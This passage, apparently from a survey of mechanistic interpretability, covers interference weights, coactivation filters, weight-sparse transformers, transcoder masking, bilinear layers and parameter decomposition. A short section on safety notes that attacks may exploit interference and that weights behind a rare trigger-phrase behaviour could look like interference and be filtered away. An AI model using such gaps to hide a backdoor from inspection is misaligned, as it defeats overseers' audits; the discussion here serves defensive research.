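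Geometry alone is not enough to identify interference, because overlap between features can be useful when they tend to occur together. For example, a feature for Paris might reasonably receive some input from a feature for France. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses a geometric definition, in which two features interfere whenever their dot product is not zero, and positive values do the most harm. But *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a case in which each feature helps to reconstruct the others in proportion to the variance they share, so the overlap strengthens the signal. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore combine geometry with statistics on how features are used. Their measure separates helpful from harmful overlap, and frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones. The loss definition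 is consistent with this approach, since it counts a helpful overlap as a real weight.

Olah and colleagues trained the toy network twice from different random starting points and plotted the two sets of weights against each other. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic's researchers had seen a similar pattern in small language models, an early sign that those models contained interference too.

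### Filtering by coactivation

The cheapest filters multiply each virtual weight by a statistic on how the two features are active together. One of these is expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed. If $a_i$ is the activation of the source feature and $a_j$ that of the target, then

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij},$$

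where $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 on tokens where the target is active and 0 elsewhere. The expectation is an average over a large body of text.

| Pair of features | Virtual weight | Average source activation, counting 0 when the target is inactive | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Often active together | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |

The first pair ranks 25 times higher by raw weight, but ERA removes it completely. Such pairs are common even among the largest weights in the 18-layer research model. Anthropic's researchers sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Above the 99.9999th percentile of positive weights, a significant proportion of connections joined features that were never active together. This suggests that those connections are interference but doesn't prove it, because they might matter on other text.

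ERA treats a faint activation of the target the same as a strong one, although weak activations are often the hardest to interpret. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

Suppose a target is active on just two tokens, at 0.1 and 9.9. One source has activations of 4 and 1 on those tokens, and another has 1 and 4. ERA multiplies both virtual weights by the same number, because each source's activations add up to 5. TWERA multiplies the first source's weight by 1.03 and the second's by 3.97.

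Both filters make the graph depend on data again. ERA is the average of a direct edge over many tokens, so it resembles a task circuit with a whole corpus as the task. A connection between two features for Welsh legal terms would score zero on a corpus without Welsh, even though its weight had not changed. The statistic can also affect the score more than the weight does. If the average source activation were 100, a weight of 0.01 would score 1 on ERA and outrank both pairs in the table.

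ERA and TWERA also miss inhibition, as coactivation filters generally do, because they count only tokens where the target is active. In the "can't answer" example, they leave out the −8 from the Michael Jordan features.

### Testing the filters on known weights

In the simple toy network, most real weights are larger than the interference, so a cutoff on size would work fairly well. Real models are harder. Olah and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, whose real and interference weights overlap in size. They built a second toy network to reproduce this. It learns to imitate

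$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v),$$

where $A$ is a random matrix of connections between 128 inputs and 128 outputs and $v$ is a constant. The network has to squeeze these connections through 16 dimensions. $A$ has eight blocks of 16 features, and about a tenth of the possible connections in each block exist. So only about 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights correspond to a connection that the network was supposed to learn.

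The researchers compared ranking weights by raw size, ERA, TWERA and how often two features are active together. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The rankings that take little compute looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total effect on the loss they captured than by how many real weights they found, since many of the real weights they missed had little effect. The researchers call this work preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in it.

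Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, repeated the test with one change, keeping the matrix that compresses the inputs fixed during training. A gradient method and their own method, which learns an order of importance by training masks of many sizes, did far better than ERA, TWERA or raw size. When they kept only the weights ranked highest in the learned order, the network reached a lower loss than the complete one, so some of the removed weights had been raising the loss.

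They also criticise testing one weight at a time. Suppose two sources are always equally active and connect to the same target with weights of 1 and −1. Their effects cancel, so removing both weights changes nothing. Removing only one breaks the cancellation and may raise the loss, so the loss definition would label both weights real.

### A one-layer language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. The model has no normalisation step, so these weights are exact products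 of its matrices. A separate error term makes up for what the transcoder misses.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to logits | 21.0 million |
| Tokens and positions to features | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Tokens and positions to logits, through attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions to features, through attention heads | 83.9 million |
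| Pairs of tokens and positions, to attention scores | 104.9 million |
| **Total** | **331.4 million** |

The expansion multiplies the number of weights by more than 100 without adding any information. Each of the 21.0-million-entry tables, for example, passes through the 256 dimensions of the stream, so about 2.3 million numbers determine all its entries. Training therefore cannot adjust the entries independently, and the changes that produce good entries also produce some bad ones.

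One interference weight appears when the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The researchers chose a one-layer model partly because its tokens and logits have obvious meanings. This weight connects a token directly to a logit, so a poor transcoder dictionary can't explain it, as it might explain a strange weight between two transcoder features.

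The model still gets the answer right because it adds the scores from several paths. The direct path, including the effect of position, promotes " Mrs" most strongly, the attention path "ely", and the MLP path "ATION". Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three, so it has the highest total.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score a weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. If $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit, and $p$ is the model's probability for each token, then

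$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

The variance gives more weight to likely tokens. It is zero if the weight raises every logit equally, which is correct because the probabilities would not change. The formula approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight, in units called nats. For a weight $w$ that affects a single logit $j$, it becomes

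$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. On a token where $s = 1$, a weight of 5 to a word with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.001. A weight of 1 to a word with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.125, or 100 times as much. The "utions" weight is in the first position. Its effectiveness is about three orders of magnitude below that of the most effective weights from "IN".

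For weights into features, the researchers also correct the error with inhibition by calculating what the feature's activation would be without the weight, including whether the feature would be active at all. In the Michael Jordan example, removing the −8 would raise the "can't answer" feature from 0 to 5, so they credit the connection with suppressing it.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, which is the loss definition from the toy model. For a weight to logit $j$, the change on one token is

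$$\Delta\ell = s w\,\mathbf{1}(j = t) + \log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big),$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. With $sw = 1$ and $p_j = 0.5$, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.62 when $j$ is the right token and lowers it by 0.38 when it is not. The weight is helpful overall if $j$ is right more than 38% of the time. "utions" is never right after "IN", so that weight can only do harm.

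Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and it takes a lot of data to find out which effect is larger. The researchers estimated effectiveness for every weight from about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes much more computation to measure for weights that do not lead directly to logits, so they measured it across the model only for random samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

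Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves upper-case continuations to the top, with "T" first and "E" second. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the raw weights are already informative, since the largest ones promote Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest raw weights promote Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

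Another feature is active on newlines in blocks of computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but information about position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. The most useful direct weights are the negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention supplies the information that the text is code, and the negative weights keep the feature mostly inactive on whitespace other than newlines. A researcher who looked only at the largest positive weights would mistake the feature for a position detector and miss the role of the negative weights.

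Almost all of the most effective weights in the model were helpful. Within each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness, so no cutoff separates them cleanly.

### What remains after filtering

Removing the least effective weights costs little at first:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
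|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

For comparison, the model's loss is 3.38 nats, and guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens would give 8.32. Removing 85% of the weights therefore loses only about 1.4% of the improvement over guessing. Choosing which weights to remove by size instead does far more damage. But the remaining 50 million weights are still 17 times as many as the original model's parameters. Keeping only 1% of the weights, which is roughly the original number of parameters, seriously harms the predictions.

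A better measure of effectiveness would probably not change this much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% were dead. If the sample is representative, about 158 million weights help at least slightly. Many of these effects are too small to distinguish from zero, but counting only the statistically clear ones still leaves tens of percent. The harmful weights matter much less than you would expect from their number, because the helpful effects in the sample total about 13 times the harmful ones.

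The count falls if we accept losing some useful weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of weights (about 8 million) account for 90% of all the positive helpfulness, and that the most helpful 13.6% (about 45 million) account for 99%. These figures assume that the effects of separate weights add up, which the example of two cancelling weights shows may be false. Selecting those weights would also require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million.

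The researchers call identifying interference "necessary but not sufficient" for reading global circuits, because a single layer still has millions of useful weights after the useless ones are removed. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. Suppose 1,000 tokens that end words each promote 1,000 tokens that begin new ones. Describing this token by token takes a million weights, while using one unit for "a word has just ended" takes only 2,000. Filtering out interference can't produce this simplification, because all million weights are useful. Researchers can look for better units by decomposing a model's parameters, or they can train models to use fewer connections.

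### Can safety research ignore interference?

Olah and colleagues suggest that interference weights may not matter much for alignment, the problem of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. These weights make the loss worse or leave it unchanged, so training does not favor building a deliberate strategy out of them. If that is right, researchers could look for dangerous mechanisms among the real weights alone. Olah and colleagues think the claim is quite likely to be true, or at least roughly true, but they are not fully convinced and say it needs serious scrutiny.

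The main reason for doubt is that interference may help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Suppose a target feature has a constant of −0.5 and receives an unwanted weight of 0.2 from each of 50 other features. On ordinary inputs, few of those features are active together, and the constant cancels their contribution. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.1 adds 1 to the target, giving it an activation of 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies this in image classifiers, where researchers can read each class's direction from the last layer and measure how much the classes overlap.

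*Toy Models of Superposition* found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, but was hesitant about how much this explains attacks on real models. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions, again with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training networks on attacked inputs made them more robust and reduced their superposition. In one comparison, the average unwanted weight in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one. But robust networks often resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition does not fully explain their robustness.

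The evidence from a real image model, ResNet18, is weaker. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change its superposition directly, so they compared versions trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the more robust versions better, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. This comparison tests whether robustness affects superposition, but not whether superposition makes the model vulnerable. They also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks exploit interference, but a simpler attack raised it only to 128.

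These studies give a good reason to keep interference weights when studying how a model could fail under attack. ERA, TWERA, effectiveness and helpfulness are all averages over ordinary data, but an attacker looks for combinations of features that ordinary data seldom contains. Filters based on these averages may therefore first remove the connections an attack would use. None of the studies tested this by removing interference weights from a language model and checking whether attacks still worked.

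The same averages can also hide a real mechanism that the model rarely uses. In the one-layer model, removing 70% of the weights eliminates every weight with an effectiveness below about $1.3 \times 10^{-10}$ nats. A weight that contributes 0.05 nats on one token in a billion has an average effectiveness of $5 \times 10^{-11}$ nats, so it would be removed. If a model had learned to behave differently after a rare trigger phrase, the weights responsible could look just like interference.

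## Models and decompositions designed to make weights readable

Filtering a finished model's weights can discard rare mechanisms and still leave too much to read, as in the one-layer model of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Researchers have therefore tried to get fewer or clearer connections by training the language model itself with few weights, building a sparsely connected substitute for it, using a type of layer whose weights are easier to analyse, or splitting existing weights into simpler parts. What the resulting circuits describe depends on the method. If researchers train a new model to be readable, its circuits describe that model, and they need separate evidence to show that any other model works the same way.

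### Training a model with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training update, they kept the entries with the largest absolute values in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the share to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight still gets updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough.

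An ordinary model can spread a concept over hundreds of channels, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream. Having very few connections pushes a model toward using only one or two channels for a concept, because each neuron can read from and write to only a few.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every neuron and channel an on/off switch and trained the switches to keep the loss low with as few nodes on as possible. They fixed each switched-off node at its average value over the training data. The edges are the non-zero weights between the remaining nodes. They aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. At a given loss, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those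 from a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit shows why the head attends to the opening quote, which an attribution graph with frozen attention would omit.

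In a 2025 post of the same title, Gao calls the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent". The weights are the same for every input, but the researchers chose which ones to include by testing them on prompts for one task, so this report calls them task circuits. The model's global connections are still unusually easy to read. The two neurons and two attention channels in the quote circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of these, and the other 32 may matter for other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of whole circuits. It finds that a substantial share of the non-zero weights are interpretable on their own, far more than in dense models, although one weight can do different things in different circuits.

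The best evidence for one of Gao and colleagues' circuits comes from prompts outside its task. The model closes nested lists by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the unpruned model does. It also closes a flat list with two brackets if an earlier code comment contains unmatched opening brackets. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists, so they may use the same averaging method, though the shared failure doesn't prove it.

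This circuit would have been hard to find from the weights alone. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could get far in tracing it without prompts for the task. They chose three circuits that seemed simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each.

Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

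A possible way around this is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. The researchers added "bridges" that translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer, and trained the pair so that a run could switch from one model to the other and still give the dense model's answer. They then changed a "quote type" channel in the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge to a four-layer dense model. This sharply raised the probability that the dense model would close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The bridge makes the sparse model a substitute for the dense one. These experiments suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but don't establish that the dense model computes it through the same circuit.

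### Small circuits that the model does not use

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. But several tests suggested that the circuits didn't reflect how the original models worked.

One test used a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these prompts right. A real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Since a model has no reason to have learned the nonsense task, the search had evidently produced the behaviour by choosing which nodes to delete.

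In the original model, a head used for the pronoun task attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive on male names and close to zero on other words in the original model, but negative on female names after pruning.

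The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The original model also got 81% of sentences right when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, apparently because they chose the opposite of the second name's gender.

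Normalisation may explain part of this. Suppose the final residual stream has length 10 and a component of 1 towards the right answer. Rescaling the stream to length 1 reduces that component to 0.1. If pruning shrinks the stream to length 1 but leaves a component of 0.5, rescaling changes nothing, so the smaller circuit appears to support the answer more strongly. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their original values, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. Fixing the factors improved performance on same-gender sentences in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one.

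Drori's evidence is mainly about pruning, and Drori doesn't conclude that sparse training is a mistake. Gao and colleagues had replaced deleted nodes with their averages, but Drori's search set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Drori thinks averages might have been more faithful, though the circuit for the pronoun task would have needed roughly 100 more nodes. The predictions about long lists are also harder to dismiss, since Gao and colleagues confirmed them in the unpruned model.

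A small circuit can also be correct but incomplete. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examined circuits for 16 individual prompts on which the model gave its answer a probability of at least 80%. Circuits of 20 neurons reproduced the model's predictions almost perfectly on average, and removing them cut the answer's probability to a median of 12% of its original value. On some prompts, much of the probability remained, which suggests that other neurons supported the same answer. Sparse weights also don't guarantee a simple computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image model made its weights more modular but didn't do the same for its computation.

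### Masking the connections of a transcoder

Researchers can also leave the language model as it is and reduce the connections in its substitute. In Drori's *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, training learns a mask over the virtual weights between features. If $V_{ij}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, the input to feature $j$ becomes

$$\sum_i M_{ij}V_{ij}z_i + b_j,$$

where each $M_{ij}$ is either 0 or 1 and training penalises the ones. A large weight between two features that never occur together can disappear, because removing it doesn't make the reconstruction worse. The coactivation filters in the previous section do something similar after training, whereas here the transcoder has to reconstruct the model's activations using the connections that remain.

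The transcoder runs in two modes. In the ordinary mode, it calculates features from the original model's residual stream. In the sparse mode, it calculates each layer's features from earlier features through the masked weights, without error terms. The sparse mode could in principle give a complete graph that runs on its own, but it needs a lot of memory, because two layers with 10,000 features each have 100 million virtual weights between them. Drori's memory-saving version calculates only the weights between active features and uses the ordinary mode to find which features should be active, so the sparse connections no longer explain why those features are active. Drori suggests a compromise in which the ordinary mode supplies a longer list of candidate features and the sparse mode determines which of them are active.

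Drori describes the early results as moderately encouraging. Reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, and both the features and their connections often seemed interpretable. If the sparse mode can run on its own, its masked weights form a global circuit of the substitute. The substitute still differs from the language model, and the mask can't restore a step that the transcoder failed to learn. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* raises this risk.

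### Layers that can be analysed without inputs

Another way to make weights readable is to change the MLP layer itself. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) considers a bilinear layer, which replaces the usual nonlinear function with multiplication:

$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the layer multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. If $w_k$ and $v_k$ are row $k$ of each matrix, neuron $k$ calculates $(w_k\cdot x)(v_k\cdot x)$. Now choose a direction in the layer's output that depends on neuron $k$ with strength $c_k$. The output in that direction is

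$$\sum_k c_k(w_k\cdot x)(v_k\cdot x) = x^{\top}Bx, \qquad B=\sum_k c_k w_kv_k^{\top}.$$

The matrix $B$ is fixed and gives a strength for every pair of inputs. Stacking the matrices for all the outputs gives a three-dimensional table of numbers, or third-order tensor, that describes the whole layer. This description doesn't require a list of active neurons, because no neuron switches on or off.

A researcher can simplify $B$ by making it symmetric, which doesn't change the output, and finding its eigenvectors. If $q_i$ are these directions and $\lambda_i$ are their eigenvalues, the output is

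$$x^{\top}Bx = \sum_i \lambda_i(q_i\cdot x)^2.$$

For example, a layer that multiplies two inputs can be rewritten as

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

The output rises when the inputs have the same sign and falls when they have opposite signs. A reader can work this out from the weights without running the layer. In a stream with 768 dimensions, one output direction has 295,296 separate pair strengths. If ten eigenvectors and their eigenvalues closely approximated these strengths, 7,690 numbers would be enough to describe nearly all of the output direction's behavior.

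In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found interpretable structure of this kind in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They report that bilinear layers perform competitively and could replace the usual activation functions. *Weight-based Decomposition* also reports that training with noise and weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the features more interpretable.

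The main difficulty is combining layers, because each bilinear layer doubles the number of inputs the model can multiply together. One layer multiplies pairs, two can multiply groups of four, and four can multiply groups of 16. Attention and normalisation add operations that the bilinear formula doesn't cover. The weights also don't show which combinations of inputs occur in real text. So the method gives an exact global description of one layer's computation, but only in a model built with bilinear layers. Applying it to an existing model with ordinary MLPs requires replacing or retraining those layers first.

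### Splitting existing weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits an ordinary model's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and any given input should need as few of them as possible. Removing the components an input doesn't need should not change the model's output.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used attributions to estimate which components were needed for a given input. A component can involve weights throughout the network, so storing each one in full takes as much memory as storing the whole model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by working with small pieces of individual weight matrices, and it tested those pieces with random ablations. Researchers applied these early versions mostly to toy models.

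Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a complete, though small, language model. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_cv_c^{\top}+\Delta,$$

where each piece $u_cv_c^{\top}$ reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. They call these pieces subcomponents. $\Delta$ contains whatever the pieces miss, and training tries to make it small and unnecessary. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share dimensions through superposition.

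A second neural network estimates how much each piece matters at each token, giving a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers multiply each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and compare the altered model's output with the original's. A piece with $g_c=1$ must stay whole, while one with $g_c=0$ can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1 and the output should stay the same.

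To catch pieces whose effects cancel, Bushnaq and colleagues test removing random combinations of the unneeded pieces and also search for the combination that does the most damage. This is stricter than removing all the unneeded pieces together. If two pieces cancel, removing only one changes the answer, so both must count as important. A commenter on Drori's post, who had seen similar problems when pruning graphs from parameter decomposition, warned that a search can get almost any result by deleting important nodes whose effects cancel.

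The pieces are the same for every prompt, but training finds them by determining which ones are necessary for each input. The pieces therefore depend on the text used for the decomposition, even though they sum to a fixed set of weights. Unlike the analysis of a bilinear layer, this method requires data.

### What the components look like in a language model

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, including its token embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues left the embeddings alone and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. Processing a token required 205 pieces on average. When they scaled the pieces only by their estimated importances, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model had reached after about 9% of its training. The decomposition therefore loses a good deal of the model's ability when reduced to the parts marked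 as important.

The method gave better predictions than transcoders trained in the usual way with a similar number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both for the same objective. Increasing the number of available pieces eightfold hardly changed how many were in use, whereas transcoders filled their larger dictionaries with narrower features. This suggests that the number of pieces in use reflects something about the model and not just the size of the dictionary.

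The method also separates attention into pieces that span several heads. One query piece and one key piece are active on nearly every token, and their fixed interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces had little effect. This account of how the model attends to recent text is only partly global, because the researchers used activations to decide the sign of the interaction and the actual attention still depends on the prompt.

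The researchers traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Ordinary pruning found a circuit of six pieces that raised the probability to 0.895. One path in the circuit carries information about the princess's gender, and the other detects the verb "lost" and supports a pronoun. The circuit also worked when the researchers replaced "princess" with "lady". But the probability fell below 0.0005 when they partly switched back on other pieces, which pruning had treated as irrelevant, in a damaging combination. When pruning took such combinations into account, it found a circuit of 150 pieces, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under this kind of attack.

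The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but they leave out much of the computation that normally promotes or suppresses competing answers. For "The prince lost", the stricter method yielded 160 pieces, 95 of which also appeared at the same position in the princess circuit (a Jaccard index of 0.44). The shared pieces include the path from the verb, but not the path that carries female gender.

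The easier test can be misleading, as a bracket-closing prompt shows. Removing the first graph's attention-output pieces in layer 1 from the original model lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. In the pruned graph, the same change left the probability at almost 1 if the other pieces stayed off. When damaging combinations of those pieces were allowed, the probability fell to 0.021, much closer to the original model's 0.015.

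Because the pieces are part of the model's own weights, researchers can also edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of one piece active at the start of emoticons, so that the model completed them with a surprised face. A standard fine-tuning method did better when trained on 947 examples, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose an unusually easy case. The edit still tests whether a learned component corresponds to a useful change in the original parameters, which a transcoder edit doesn't test.

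### When explanations of single prompts add up

Bushnaq and colleagues require the pieces a prompt doesn't need to be harmless in any combination because they want to merge explanations of separate prompts. Suppose prompt 1 needs the pieces in $S_1$ and prompt 2 needs those in $S_2$. If the decomposition meets the requirement, a model containing all the pieces in $S_1\cup S_2$ should still give the right output on both prompts, since the extra pieces are harmless to each. One could then merge circuits for more and more prompts into an account of the whole model.

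Without this requirement, a decomposition could contain a separate component for every prompt. Each component would give the right answer on its own prompt, and one more could make up the difference between their sum and the original weights. Such a decomposition would reproduce the training examples perfectly but would not show how the model computes its answers.

The current decomposition only partly meets the requirement. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and 25 after 160 steps. Complete resistance may not be desirable, because an attacker could combine many tiny interference effects that would almost never matter in practice. The researchers don't know how much resistance is enough for explanations to add up.

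A decomposition can have fixed pieces without giving a fixed circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues measure most connections between pieces with gradients on one prompt, and these connections can change when the MLP neurons' activations or the attention patterns change. Their graphs are therefore instance circuits built from global parts of the original model. Turning them into a global circuit would require a description of how the pieces interact at each nonlinearity, which the researchers have only begun to study.

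## What each kind of circuit shows about stored knowledge

A model's weights are the only part of it that carries over from one prompt to the next, so anything it learned about the world in training must be in them. But "the model knows that Michael Jordan plays basketball" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence, so it is too simple to say that a global circuit shows what a model knows and an instance circuit shows what it used.

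| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| The weights encode the association | Some procedure recovers the answer from the model, and neither the procedure nor the prompt could have supplied it |
| Some prompt can retrieve it | The model gives the answer to at least one prompt, and gives other answers about other people |
| The model used it on this prompt | Changing the parts that carry the association changes the answer to this prompt |
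| It sits in a particular place | Changes there alter the fact, equally well-chosen changes elsewhere do not, and other questions that need the fact depend on the same place |

If a model uses an association to answer a prompt, then that prompt retrieves it and the weights must encode it. But a model may also encode a fact that no ordinary question retrieves. It may also give a correct answer without using the fact, since a model that answers "basketball" for every athlete will be right about Michael Jordan. Knowing that the weights encode an association doesn't show where it is stored, because a model could spread it over many layers or hold several copies of it.

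### What the Michael Jordan graph establishes

The graph that Ameisen and colleagues made for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" gives good evidence that their 18-layer model used the association on that prompt. The model combines the route from "plays" and "sport" with the route from Jordan's name. Some invented scores show how the routes could work together:

| | "basketball" | "football" | "NBA" |
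|---|---|---|---|
| Route from "plays" and "sport" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Route from the name | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Without the name route, "basketball" ties with "football", and without the sport route, it ties with "NBA", which fits Jordan but doesn't answer the question. The model needs both routes to single out "basketball", but only the name route carries information about Jordan.

Besides suppressing the start of each route, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a group of features for discussions of basketball, partway along the name route. This also had a large effect on the answer, as expected if the name acts through those features. But the graph has direct edges from the name to the answer that pass only through attention heads, so the basketball features probably don't carry the whole association.

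The prompt never mentions basketball, so the correct answer is also evidence that the weights encode the association and that this prompt can retrieve it. The graph shows much less about where the association is stored. The researchers think a complex set of mechanisms adds information about Jordan to the residual stream at his surname, and their diagram groups the features involved into one box. The box includes features for the name "Michael", a first-layer feature that already responds to the full name, and features for other celebrities.

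We also can't tell from this graph how the model would handle a paraphrase. Heads never attend to later tokens, so every prompt that begins "Fact: Michael Jordan" produces the same activations at "Jordan". But a different ending could change what the heads carry to the final token. A paraphrase such as "The sport that Michael Jordan plays is" could also change the activations at the name, because different words come before it.

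The reverse question, such as who the most famous basketball player is, depends on different weights. To answer it, a basketball feature would have to activate a feature for saying "Jordan". The virtual weight for that connection comes from a different pair of vectors than the virtual weight from a Jordan feature to a basketball feature. The architecture allows one connection to be strong while the other is weak, so a model could answer one question but not the other.

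Other facts about Jordan, such as his birthplace, may depend on features that aren't in this graph. If some basketball features are active at his surname, they will be active even when the text after it is about his birthplace, so finding them active wouldn't show that the model used them.

The model may have other routes to "basketball" that the graph doesn't show, such as one that works by redirecting attention or a backup that appears only when the usual route fails. The graph also doesn't show why the model answered instead of declining, which may depend on known-entity features suppressing "can't answer" features.

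### Reading facts from an MLP layer

To find facts that no one has thought to ask about, researchers have tried reading them from the weights. The idea goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who treated each neuron in an MLP layer as a small memory. Leaving out constants, the layer's output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\,v_i,$$

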